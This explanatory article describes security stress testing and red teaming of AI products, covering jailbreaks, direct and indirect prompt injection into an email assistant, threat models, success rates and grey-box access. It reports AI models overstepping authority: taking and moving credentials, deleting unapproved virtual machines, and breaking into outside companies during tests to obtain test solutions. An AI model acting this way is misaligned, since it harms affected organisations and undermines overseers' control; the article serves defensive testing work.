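# Security stress testing of AI systems: targeted tests and regular comprehensive tests

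## What is a security stress test of an AI system?

A security stress test of an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make it fail, in order to find weaknesses before someone hostile does, while the developer can still repair them or hold the product back. Before the test starts, the testers write down who the imagined attacker is, what the attacker wants, how much time or computing power the attack may use and what will count as a failure. Developers combine two kinds of test. A targeted test searches deeply for failures in one or a few dangerous scenarios, usually with experts or heavy computation. A comprehensive test follows a fixed plan to sample many scenarios, classes of attack and parts of a product, so that the developer can compare results over time.

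Much of this work is called red teaming, which means testing by people or programs that act as attackers and adapt to what they see. Official definitions vary. The glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers any structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often with the developer's cooperation. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), restricts the term to third-party evaluation, which would exclude in-house teams at companies such as Microsoft. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, criticises calling all AI testing red teaming, because red teaming is only one phase of a longer process.

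*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) instead ties the colour to the Soviet Union, the presumed enemy during the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government. In the 1980s the National Security Agency used red teams to test classified computer systems, and other organisations hired "tiger teams" of specialists for similar work. Microsoft did not set up its AI red team until 2018, the year in which *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) said that systematic stress-testing of real-world AI systems had "only just begun". Less than a year after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what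 Majumdar and colleagues call the largest AI red-teaming exercise ever.

### The model and the product around it

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. People nearly always use one as part of a product, which combines the model with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), tools such as a search engine or a mailbox, permissions that limit those tools, and safeguards. A safeguard is any layer that prevents or limits harm. Examples include training the model to refuse, classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, a confirmation step before a risky action, and the suspension of abusive accounts.

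In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) sort the products that Microsoft's team has attacked into "models" and "systems" along this line. They warn that results from one may not carry over to the other. An attack that works on the model alone can fail against a product whose filter catches it. A product can also have a weakness in a part that has nothing to do with AI. In one Microsoft operation, an outdated video-processing component might have let an attacker reach the service's internal resources. Testing the model would not have found this weakness. The fix was to update the software and isolate the component from the network.

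Testers therefore have to state what they attacked. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a family of models, the jailbreak scores come from the model without the full set of production safeguards, so they measure one layer of defence. OWASP's *AI security testing*, guidance from a software security non-profit, recommends sending attacks through the product's normal interface, with filters on and the same model version, tools and permissions that customers get. Each approach is reasonable for its purpose. The product may still block attacks that succeed against the model alone, and a good score for the product doesn't show how much of its protection depends on a single filter.

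### An email assistant under attack

An assistant that can read a person's email and send messages on their behalf can fail in several ways that are easy to confuse.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help that its developer trained it to refuse. For example, the owner of a mailbox asks an email assistant for a fraudulent message that imitates a bank. The assistant declines, but the owner finds a wording that gets it to write the message, which harms whoever receives it. A jailbreak that works across many prohibited requests without redesign is called a universal jailbreak.

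A prompt injection is an instruction that tries to override instructions of higher authority. If the company that supplies an assistant has told it never to send attachments outside the firm, an employee who types a command meant to cancel that rule is attempting a direct prompt injection. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the instruction in content the assistant will process. For example, a stranger hides an instruction in an email, and when the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant treats it as a command. NIST (2025), in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, notes that the victim of an indirect injection is often the assistant's user. Its examples include an email client that forwards messages to an attacker's inbox, and one that sends copies of the malicious message to everyone in the contact list, so that the attack spreads like a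 computer worm.

An attacker can cause a data leak in several ways, including through indirect injection or badly set permissions. OWASP counts it as a failure when the search component fetches documents that the user has no right to see, even if the model then declines to use them. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes a flaw, since patched, that could have let attackers extract sensitive information from Microsoft's assistant without any action by the user. Willison (2025), a software developer who tracks such cases, sees the same pattern in a dozen products and identifies its three elements: access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted sources, and a way to send data out. An assistant designed to read and send email has all three.

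These categories overlap, since an attacker can hide a jailbreak inside an injected email. They also share a cause, which is that a language model receives instructions and data as one run of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. NIST compares this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text entered as data runs as a database command.

OpenAI tests the two routes of injection separately, and the results differ. On known attacks arriving through connectors, which link a model to outside services, the robustness score rose from 0.649 for GPT-5.1 to 1.000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of the new family. On stronger attacks through search results and function calls, it rose from 0.423 to 0.910. A perfect score on known attacks does not mean the model is immune to new ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that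 when OpenAI added results from an automated attacker that looks for new attacks, failure rates were low for direct injection but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often.

To turn worries like these into a test, the tester starts from a threat model, which describes who might attack, with what access and resources, and for what purpose. The tester then writes scenarios, each specifying an attacker, entry point, asset, harm and success condition. In one possible scenario for the email assistant, a stranger who knows only the address (attacker) sends a message (entry point) to obtain salary records in the mailbox (asset), which would expose staff (harm). The attack succeeds if a marker planted in those records reaches an outside account (success condition). The tester may have grey-box access, meaning they can see some internals that an outsider can't, such as the classifier's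 verdicts. A careful tester also counts over-refusals, or refusals of legitimate requests, because an assistant that ignored every email containing an instruction would resist injection very well but would be useless to an employee whose manager sends instructions by email.

### Breadth and timing

The breadth of a security stress test (one scenario or many) and its timing (once or repeatedly) are separate choices, and all four combinations exist. NIST's catalogue lists "broad automated vulnerability assessments" alongside "targeted expert red teaming". This common pairing can give the false impression that targeted tests happen once, before launch, while broad ones run routinely.

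| Breadth and timing | For the email assistant | A real case |
|---|---|---|
| One scenario, once | Specialists spend two weeks before launch trying to make an incoming email trigger the forwarding of private mail | Microsoft's red team examined whether a model could talk people into scams by voice (Bullwinkel and colleagues) |
| One scenario, repeatedly | After every update, a program searches for new emails that trigger forwarding | Automated red teaming, used before launch to hunt for universal jailbreaks, continues during deployment (OpenAI) |
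| Many scenarios, once | A public event invites hundreds of people to break the assistant in any way they can | The DEF CON exercise of 2023 (Majumdar and colleagues) |
| Many scenarios, repeatedly | Each month testers run the same plan across fraud, leaks, injection and account takeover | Repeated rounds of attack and repair on the Phi-3 models, across many kinds of harm (Bullwinkel and colleagues) |

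The kind of test in the second row can take a lot of computing power. OpenAI's search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 processor, or about eighty years. Breadth alone doesn't make a test comprehensive, as the third row shows. Without a fixed plan that someone can run again, next year's crowd will try different things, and nobody can tell whether a change in the results comes from the product or the crowd.

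Tests need to be repeated because, as NIST notes, an evaluation measures vulnerability at one moment, and new attacks, further training data or better capabilities can change the result. Changes to the product can have the same effect. If the email assistant gains access to a calendar and a payment service, an injected instruction that was previously harmless may cost money, even if the underlying model stays the same. The easiest way to repeat tests is with a regression suite, a stored set of past failures and standard cases that the developer runs on every new version.

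### Benchmarks, capability evaluations and penetration tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed method of scoring. It lets testers compare models because every model is tested on the same items. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that benchmarks measure harms that somebody has already defined, whereas a red team can discover harms that nobody has listed and tailor its attacks to one product's circumstances. Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI replaced an earlier set of safety questions with harder conversations because its models had come close to the maximum score. A comprehensive test is more like a benchmark than a targeted test is, and a regression suite is in effect a private benchmark made of old attacks. Unlike a benchmark, though, a comprehensive test can have a plan that fixes which scenarios and product surfaces the testers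 cover but still lets the attacker adapt within them.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller Terra could discover software vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits, but could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. A stress test of safeguards then checks whether people the developer means to exclude can still use those capabilities. Capability results guide which risks to stress test. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest, for example, that a small model with only rudimentary knowledge of chemical weapons may not need testing for that risk at all.

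Penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into an organisation's software and networks within agreed limits, is the practice most similar to a security stress test of an AI system. SC Media, a trade publication, says that penetration testers exploit code to gain access and get the same result each time, while AI red teamers manipulate a model's behaviour and get results that vary. It is right about repeatability but wrong that success against AI never means gaining system privileges. Microsoft's red team operations have sought passwords and remote code execution, and at least one extracted private user data.

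*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems differ from conventional software mainly in how they fail. A conventional vulnerability usually comes from an isolated mistake that a small code change can repair. AI models can fail in ways nobody predicted, the causes are hard to trace, and many of the failures have no known patch. The paper calls this a difference of degree, since Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, has no general fix either. It concludes that AI red teaming should be a branch of conventional red teaming, because attackers target the weakest component whether or not it is AI. The two communities have much to learn from each other. In a review of 69 papers on conventional red teams and 99 on AI red teams, none of the conventional papers reported exploiting an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported scanning for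 or exploiting ordinary software flaws.

Some practitioners disagree and want separate reporting centres and bounty schemes for AI flaws, because they think structures borrowed from conventional security would stifle a young field. This may be a fair argument for separate institutions, but it is a weaker argument for testing a product's AI flaws separately, because the owner of a mailbox loses the same messages whether an injected instruction or a misconfigured server exposes them. OWASP describes AI security testing separately from conventional penetration testing, but advises combining the two for AI agents.

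### Why the same input can give different outputs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every candidate token, converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero the model always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same input should give the same output.

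In practice it often does not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition affects the sum. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the batch size, which varies with traffic, can change the order of the additions. A user's scores therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is. When two candidate words have nearly equal scores, that difference is enough to swap their order, and everything after that word may differ.

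*The Non-Determinism Tax* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes a test in which Thinking Machines sent the same request 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. The completions first differed at the 103rd token, where the runs split 992 to 8 between "Queens, New York" and "New York City". This difference did not matter, but a tester who sent the request only once would very probably have missed the rarer wording.

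One successful attack proves that a failure is possible but gives little idea of how often it happens, and one unsuccessful attempt proves almost nothing. OWASP therefore advises running each test several times and reporting rates instead of a single pass or fail, without dismissing a grave outcome because it is rare. When Microsoft's team looked for gender bias in an image generator, it sent each prompt 50 times.

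Results are usually summarized as an attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed, which should be reported with its unit. Suppose testers try 20 scenarios against the email assistant, 50 times each, and succeed once in each of 10 scenarios. The rate is 1 percent per attempt but 50 percent per scenario. OpenAI counts by attempt when its automated attacker tries prompt injection, but for jailbreaks it reports the model's worst-case success rate at resisting attacks, which is harder to keep high as the attacker's budget grows. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, add that a rate applies to the session in which it was measured and may not be reproducible, and that it means little unless the attacks suit the product. For example, a banking chatbot that withstands a thousand attacks unrelated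 to banking may still reveal an account balance.

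## Which risk scenarios are tested, and how are they chosen?

A developer can't test every way a product might fail, so someone has to choose what to test, starting with the threat model. For the email assistant, a first version might be "someone outside the firm may use the assistant to steal information". Two testers working from that sentence would attack different things and could not compare their results. To be testable, the threat model must specify who the outsider is, what the outsider can access and what counts as theft.

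### From threat model to scenario

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents (systems in which a model chooses actions and carries them out through tools), distinguishes five classes of attacker. An unprivileged outsider talks to the agent with no more access than any other user. A malicious content provider controls a web page, document or message that the agent will read, but does not talk to the agent directly. A supply-chain attacker tampers with a component before the firm installs it. An insider can edit the system prompt or switch off logging. The fifth class of attacker has taken over a service that the agent trusts, so hostile instructions arrive through a legitimate channel. A test that consists of emails from strangers covers only the malicious content provider.

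The survey also lists four assets an attacker might target: sensitive data, credentials such as passwords and access keys, the machines and paid services behind the agent, and the integrity of the agent's behaviour. Five attackers, four assets and four entry points (for example, the body of an email, an attachment, a linked page and a calendar invitation) make 80 combinations, not counting the different harms to look for. The tester removes the many combinations that make no sense.

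For the rest, the tester traces the attack step by step. Dehghantanha draws each path as a graph from the attacker's content to the unsafe action and marks every link with the technique and the conditions it needs. For an injected email, the path runs from the stranger's message through the requested summary to the tool that sends mail. The graph shows where a safeguard could stop the attack and what the test environment must contain. If the sending tool is disabled in the test mailbox, the attack will fail for a reason that doesn't apply to the real product.

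The success condition is the easiest part to get wrong. Counting every summary that repeats the stranger's instruction would include cases in which nothing left the mailbox, while counting only mail that reaches an outside address would miss cases in which the assistant saves a poisoned draft for its owner to send. Two of the capability tests that OpenAI ran on GPT-5.6 show how this choice affects scores. In ExploitGym, where a model tries to turn a known software flaw into a working attack, the model gets credit only if it retrieves a secret from outside its permitted area and a judge confirms that it used the intended flaw. ExploitBench, a similar test on Chrome's JavaScript engine, gives credit for 16 steps towards full control. A model that usually gets halfway would therefore score close to zero on ExploitGym but fairly well on ExploitBench.

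Some attacks also succeed long before they do any damage. Dehghantanha separates outcomes, such as data theft and fraud, from enablers, such as gaining extra privileges or planting an instruction in the agent's long-term memory. If an attacker gets the email assistant to remember a false rule ("copy invoices to this address"), the breach is serious even before the assistant sends any invoices. A scenario for this attack needs a second session, perhaps days later, to check whether the assistant still follows the rule.

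### Likely harms and severe ones

The usual way to rank scenarios is by expected harm, which is how often a scenario happens multiplied by the loss it causes each time. The table ranks scenarios for the email assistant this way. All the numbers are invented, and the losses include both the supplier's and its customers'.

| Scenario | Incidents per year (invented) | Loss per incident (invented) | Expected loss per year |
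|---|---|---|---|
| An injected email makes the assistant forward private mail | 4 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| The assistant shows an employee a file that the employee has no right to see | 6 | $20,000 | $120,000 |
| The assistant deletes the wrong folder, with no attacker involved | 20 | $5,000 | $100,000 |
| An email that copies itself takes over the assistant at every customer firm | 0.0002 (once in 5,000 years) | $400 million | $80,000 |
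| The assistant drafts an abusive message | 100 | $500 | $50,000 |

A budget for three scenarios would exclude the self-copying email, but its rank depends on how often it happens, which nobody knows. If it happened once in 500 years, its expected loss would be $800,000 and it would rank first by a wide margin. Ten years without an incident wouldn't show which estimate is right, because the probability of that is 98 percent under the higher estimate and 99.8 percent under the lower one. Experience does correct the estimates in the other rows. For example, a supplier that underestimates how often folders are wrongly deleted will find out within weeks.

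Expected loss is also the same for 8,000 losses of $50,000 spread over many years as for a single loss of $400 million, although the supplier might survive the small losses and not the large one. Calculating it also means assuming that the frequencies are fixed, which is reasonable for accidents but not for attacks, because an attacker who finds mail forwarding blocked will try something else.

Grading systems with more factors can have the same weakness. *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究* (贾, 张 and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese study of risk analysis for large language models, sorts risks into high, medium and low with an adapted form of DREAD. DREAD is an older scheme from software security, named after its five factors: damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Three of the five concern how easy an attack is to carry out. In a plain average, a hard attack with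 terrible consequences can therefore rank below an easy one with mild consequences.

A common-sense remedy is to keep two lists of scenarios. The first contains every scenario whose loss would exceed some threshold, and the supplier tests all of these, however rare they are estimated to be. The second contains the rest, and the supplier divides its remaining effort among them according to expected loss. Because the threshold is arbitrary and testers can imagine endless catastrophes, a scenario should go on the first list only if there is a traceable path to the loss or evidence that the model has the necessary capability.

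### The main families of scenario

Nearly every test plan for an agent includes indirect prompt injection, and the entry point largely determines the harm. Through email, an attacker usually wants mail forwarded or sent. Through a web page, the attacker can steer whatever the agent does next in the browser. Injection through code is more harmful. Dehghantanha describes a coding assistant with web access and a command line, whose user asks it to find and set up a popular project. The attacker has planted an instruction in the project's description file, and the assistant downloads and runs the attacker's program. The survey cites a study that found 19 flaws that let attackers run code remotely, across 11 software frameworks for building agents. Models are improving, and OpenAI describes its newer GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

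Data leaks and credential leaks should be tested in separate scenarios because a stolen credential can give access to other systems. OpenAI reports a case from its internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol in which a job on a remote machine could not read its files in the cloud. The model searched hidden credential stores on the local machine, copied access tokens to the remote one and restarted the job. The user had asked it to keep the job running but had not authorised it to find and move credentials. A test that checks only whether data reaches an outsider would miss this failure.

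In another case from the same source, a user allowed the model to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a shared server). When it couldn't find them by name, it chose three others without asking, stopped the processes running on them and force-removed working folders. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might have been lost. Scenarios for destructive actions can therefore consist of an ordinary request and an obstacle, without an attacker. OpenAI tests for this by putting a user's changes in the way of a coding task and checking whether the model completes the task without overwriting them. A separate test checks whether the model asks for confirmation before taking risky actions on a computer.

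Harmful content includes harassment, sexual material, gore, and bad responses to people in a mental health crisis. OpenAI tests for problems with mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm by having simulated users hold conversations of many turns with the model. These tests count a violation in any reply, while OpenAI's standard tests grade only the last one. This catches a model whose replies start out safe but gradually get worse.

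Tests need separate scenarios for minors. ChatGPT applies stricter limits on sexual content and gore to users whom OpenAI believes to be under 18, based partly on an age-prediction system. This protection can fail because the system classifies a child as an adult, or because ChatGPT shows restricted content to a child who was correctly identified. Tests that use accounts already marked as belonging to minors can detect only the second failure.

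Content risks are also the easiest for developers to think of. The cybersecurity bureau of China's Ministry of Public Security inspected registered AI services and concluded that most operators focus on reducing the model's wrong outputs and lack verifiable control over where outputs and data go, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题*.

Tampered components are harder to test for because the attack happens before the product runs. Dehghantanha gives the example of a calculator plug-in that works normally until a particular phrase triggers it, and then acts with all the agent's privileges. An attacker can also alter the model itself, or plant a few documents in the collection that an assistant searches for its answers. Conversing with a clean copy of the product won't reveal any of these attacks, so the tester has to install an altered component and check whether any part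 of the product detects it.

The remaining family is deliberate misuse for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons. The user is attacking people outside the product's customer base, so customers may never complain. Most of the severe but rare scenarios belong to this family, and developers use different evidence to choose among them.

### Where the likelihoods come from

A developer with many users can use its own records to estimate how often common harms occur. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduces a way to do this for an unreleased model. The developer takes past conversations with an existing model, removes the last reply from each, and has the new model write another. A program then labels the replies that break a rule, and the developer uses their share as a forecast of the rate after release.

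For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI replayed ChatGPT conversations with the earlier GPT-5.5. It drew them at random from users who allow it to use their data, and left out conversations with images or other media. OpenAI forecast about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns. It also forecast that violations involving sexual content would rise from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of turns, and that disallowed responses on mental health would fall from 0.03 to 0.02 percent.

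OpenAI also tested the accuracy of such forecasts by replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself and comparing the simulated rates with the real ones. It expressed each error as a ratio, so forecasts of twice the true rate and half the true rate both count as 2x. The median error across categories was 1.2x. An error of that size would put the true harassment rate between 7.2 and 10.3 per 100,000. Errors were larger in the rarer categories, where a few cases can move the rate. The check uses the same model and the same conversations, so it leaves out any change in what people ask once a new model arrives.

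*Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, the technical paper behind the method, says that it improves on written test questions because real conversations contain few of the cues by which a model might recognise a test, and because the developer can compare the forecast with what happens after release. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that in trials with GPT-5 models the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92 percent of the time. The comparison after release has proved harder to keep up in practice. OpenAI could not fairly check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the procedure in the meantime.

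Agents are harder to replay because they act on files and services that no longer exist in the same state. OpenAI has a second model imitate the tools' responses. A judge model asked to pick the real record from a pair chose the simulated one 42 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The simulation indicated that seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, would be more common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5. Monitoring of the new model's use inside OpenAI showed an increase of similar size.

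All of this measures ordinary use. A replay produces only one new reply to an old conversation, so it can't show how an attacker would rewrite a request after the new model refuses it. Any attackers in the old conversations tailored their requests to the old model. Rare attacks may also be missing from the sample. If one turn in ten million belongs to a serious attack, a random sample of 100,000 turns has about a 1 percent chance of containing one. A more capable model may also attract people who had no use for the old one. OpenAI therefore presents the method as an addition to targeted evaluations and red teaming.

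Public tests also help testers decide which kinds of vulnerability to include in a plan. In China's 2025 public test of live AI products, participants found 281 vulnerabilities, of which 177 were specific to large models. A test confined to the model could have missed the other 104 (37 percent). The later police inspections found a similar mixture. Lianhe Zaobao lists weak passwords and unauthorised access alongside prompt injection, improper handling of outputs and supply-chain flaws. The counts from public tests are poor estimates of likelihood, because criminals may never exploit a vulnerability that volunteers find, and the number found depends on how many people looked and for how long.

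There are few incidents of severe misuse, so developers rely on capability evaluations and expert judgement. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran GPT-5.6 Sol on a simulated 32-step attack against a corporate network. OpenAI reports that the model completed the attack in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The institute concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks if it already had a foothold and someone directed it to attack, but added that the simulated networks were simpler and smaller than real ones. The security company Irregular tested the model on new flaws in current products, and it solved 5 of 44 easy challenges and none of the 9 hardest. Results like these show which attacks have become feasible, but not how many people will attempt them.

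### The severe scenarios that OpenAI puts first

In cybersecurity, OpenAI prioritizes three pathways that it considers capable of catastrophic harm. The first is an intrusion into industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as power stations and factories. The second is an attack that uses a flaw in widely used software to run code remotely and spreads between machines without human help. The third is a breach of international banking systems that costs billions of dollars.

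For each pathway, OpenAI asks what currently holds attackers back. It concludes that mid-tier states, cyberterrorist groups and criminal organisations are short of skills, staff time, hardware and money. A scenario belongs in the test plan if the model could remove one of those shortages. Because GPT-5.6's gains matter most against poorly defended targets, OpenAI also includes a more mundane but likely threat, people of moderate skill who attack many such targets at once.

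This threat model also determines which jailbreaks matter most. A serious cyberattack with an AI agent takes dozens to hundreds of turns. OpenAI argues that if each turn needs its own jailbreak, the effort required of the attacker grows exponentially, so its tests concentrate on universal jailbreaks. This argument depends on what happens after a failed jailbreak, such as whether the company suspends the account. Suppose each jailbreak works 90 percent of the time and the attack takes 100 turns. If a single failure ends the attack, the chance of success is about 1 in 38,000. If the attacker can simply try again, the whole attack takes about 111 attempts, which is hardly a deterrent. A scenario that omits account enforcement therefore can't test the argument.

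In its biological and chemical threat model, OpenAI worries mainly about novices who might use a model's help to obtain or make known agents. It also worries about experts who might use that help to modify and use known biological agents. It expects both groups to rely mainly on persistent questioning about topics with both peaceful and hostile uses. Because they would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps, OpenAI worries less about a single answer that slips past one safeguard. For its tests, the company worked with outside experts to lay out the stages of one detailed example, which it used to probe its safeguards in depth. It also wrote broader scenarios for other agents and routes of attack.

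It has also begun to prepare for models that could help an expert develop a new kind of threat, or complete the whole process without human involvement. It wrote four scenarios for this and keeps them secret because the descriptions might help an attacker. Trusted outsiders who saw them helped produce six substitute tasks. When red teamers attempted those tasks, the safeguards caught 93.5 percent of the key prompts in an early result. The secrecy is reasonable, but most outside readers cannot judge how closely the substitutes resemble the real danger, and therefore how informative the 93.5 percent figure is. Expert campaigns that use these threat models to attack safeguards are a form of targeted test.

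### Catalogues and what they leave out

Many of the scenarios in use come from two public catalogues. OWASP publishes a list of ten risks for applications built on language models. ATLAS, from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, catalogues the tactics and techniques of people who attack AI systems. Dehghantanha maps attacks on agents to both. The catalogues help testers consider risks they might otherwise overlook. For example, OWASP's tenth risk, "unbounded consumption", covers an attacker who only wants to run up the bill of the email assistant's owner. ATLAS has an entry for prompts that copy themselves, the technique behind the rare catastrophe in the table of invented numbers.

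The OWASP list describes weaknesses in an application, and its 2025 edition includes "excessive agency", which fits the deletion of the wrong virtual machines well. It has no separate entry for a user who gets help with a biological weapon from a product that is otherwise working normally, so a supplier that tested only the ten items could miss the most serious family of risk scenarios. The list also does not specify an attacker, an asset or a success condition for each weakness, so the supplier still has to take each item through the steps from threat model to scenario.

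ATLAS covers attackers' methods better than it covers failures with no attacker, such as the wrongly deleted machines. The incidents of summer 2026 are harder to classify. World Journal's *AI對網路安全的「雙刃劍」效應 日益凸顯* reports that several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, exploited an unknown flaw in other companies' software during an OpenAI cybersecurity test, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They had inferred that it might hold the data and solutions for their test. Anthropic, another AI developer, reviewed about 141,000 records of its own cybersecurity evaluations and found that its models had entered the live systems of three organisations without permission. A catalogue of techniques can describe each step of such a break-in, but a threat model limited to human attackers would not have included the scenario, because the intruder was the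 system under test.

Neither catalogue gives the frequency of attacks on a particular product. Incident records only partly fill this gap, since they contain only what somebody noticed and reported, and reporting depends on whether companies invite it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods) compares the policies under which 264 AI vendors accept reports of flaws with 320 AI incidents and 260 academic articles, because repairs rely on vendors receiving and rewarding such reports. The title describes a kind of harm that tends to fall outside both the catalogues and bug reports, in which the product works as designed but helps someone its designers did not mean to help. For example, the email assistant might write a fluent, personal message to each of a thousand strangers for a fraudster, who would need no jailbreak because each message looks harmless on its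 own.

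## How does a targeted stress test work?

A targeted test covers only one scenario, or a few that share the same danger. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) divides the work into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, mapping the attack surface (every part of the product an attacker can reach), exploitation, persistence (keeping access once inside), impact assessment, reporting and remediation. Testers settle the test's design during planning, and that design largely determines what the result will mean.

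### Designing the test

A targeted stress test starts with a question that a test can answer. For example, can two specialists, working for two weeks as outsiders who know only an employee's email address, get salary records out of the mailbox while every safeguard is on? The question determines which parts of the system the testers attack. If the developer wants to know whether the model alone obeys instructions hidden in emails, the testers should switch the filters off.

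Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to write the scenario by starting from the harm and working backwards to the paths that lead to it. Their example also involves an email assistant, which shows its owner a malicious link because a scammer hid an instruction in an email. The harm depends on what the link does, since it might steal data or install malware. A tester who started from the attack might count the appearance of the link as the failure and never consider what would happen if the owner clicked it.

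The testers need enough expertise to recognise a failure as well as to cause one. It takes a biologist to judge whether laboratory instructions would work, for example, although anyone can see that a message has left the mailbox. Familiarity with the product also helps. OpenAI uses the same outside organisations for many launches so that they can build on earlier attacks without relearning its rules each time. But experienced testers may keep trying what worked before, which is a reason to include a newcomer.

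The budget may be set in working hours for people, or in turns, tokens and money for programs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the cap on computing power changes how capable an AI agent appears to be. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a December 2026 case in which AISI tested OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. GPT-6 Astra broke in on every run it completed, but its median run took 42.6 hours, so a 24-hour limit would have turned at least half of those successes into failures. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168.

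The testers should choose a stopping rule before they begin, because otherwise they can stop whenever the result suits them. Stopping at the first success shows that an attack is possible but may leave other routes undiscovered. The number of runs matters more if the testers want to estimate how often an attack works. When an attack works about 30 percent of the time, 100 runs give a margin of error of roughly 9 percentage points either way, and halving that margin takes 400 runs. AISI has released optstop, a tool that keeps an evaluation running where the results are uncertain and stops it where they are precise or stable enough.

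Severity ratings also need written rules, since two people can read the same conversation and disagree about how bad it is. For the email assistant, a finding might be critical if salary records reach an outside address without any action by the owner, and medium if the assistant only drafts the message and the owner would still have to send it.

Finally, the report should list the product version, the active safeguards, the testers' access, the exact steps and the number of attempts, including failed ones, so that someone else can repeat the attack. These details could also help a criminal, so OpenAI kept some of them in an internal report on GPT-5.6's safeguards and published a summary. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the fixes.

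### What the testers can see

The testers' level of access has the largest effect on how a reader should interpret the result. Testers usually describe access by how much of the product's workings they can see, but a developer can also remove a safeguard during the test.

| Access | What the testers have | What a successful attack shows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The product as any customer gets it | An outsider with similar skill and time could do the same |
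| Grey-box | The product plus some internals, such as classifier verdicts | The weakness exists, but an outsider would probably take longer to find it |
| White-box | The model's internal parameters, and sometimes the surrounding code | The weakness exists, but finding it may require a copy of the model |
| A safeguard switched off | The model or product without one of its layers | The remaining layers failed, but the complete product might not |

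Testers with white-box access can use gradient-based attacks, which calculate how to change an input to move the model towards a chosen output. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that most commercial systems do not give outsiders the access these attacks typically require.

Testers with grey-box access find more weaknesses per hour because they can see why an attack failed. In GPT-5.6, a harmful request has to get past the model's own training and then a fast classifier that detects whether the conversation concerns biology or cybersecurity. If the classifier flags it, a second model, the safety reasoner, decides whether to block the answer. An outsider sees only that the attack failed, while a tester with grey-box access can also see which layer caught it and read the safety reasoner's reasoning.

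Seeing which layer blocked an attack can save a tester many attempts. As a simplified example, suppose a system has three independent layers of defense, and a tester has ten ideas for getting past each one, only one of which works. A tester who can see which layer blocked the attack can get past the layers one at a time, in at most 30 attempts. A tester who sees only that the attack failed may have to try all 1,000 combinations. The real difference is probably smaller, because layers overlap and outsiders get some clues. For example, a refusal in the model's own words looks different from an answer that a filter has cut off.

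The same advantage means that a grey-box test overstates how easily an outsider would succeed. If invited testers find a jailbreak in ten hours, an outsider might need weeks and might lose the account along the way, since OpenAI can restrict or ban users who repeatedly seek prohibited help. But once somebody has published a jailbreak, other people can use it without seeing any classifier verdicts. A developer should therefore treat the weakness as real, even though ten hours is a poor estimate of how long an attacker would need to find it. To get a better estimate, the developer could give a second team the same budget but only a customer's view of the product.

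Testers can also have more access than intended. In the Zero Energy test, according to Help Net Security, a configuration error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI disclosed the error, but the test did not measure the whole planned attack because of it.

### Four organisations test GPT-5.6

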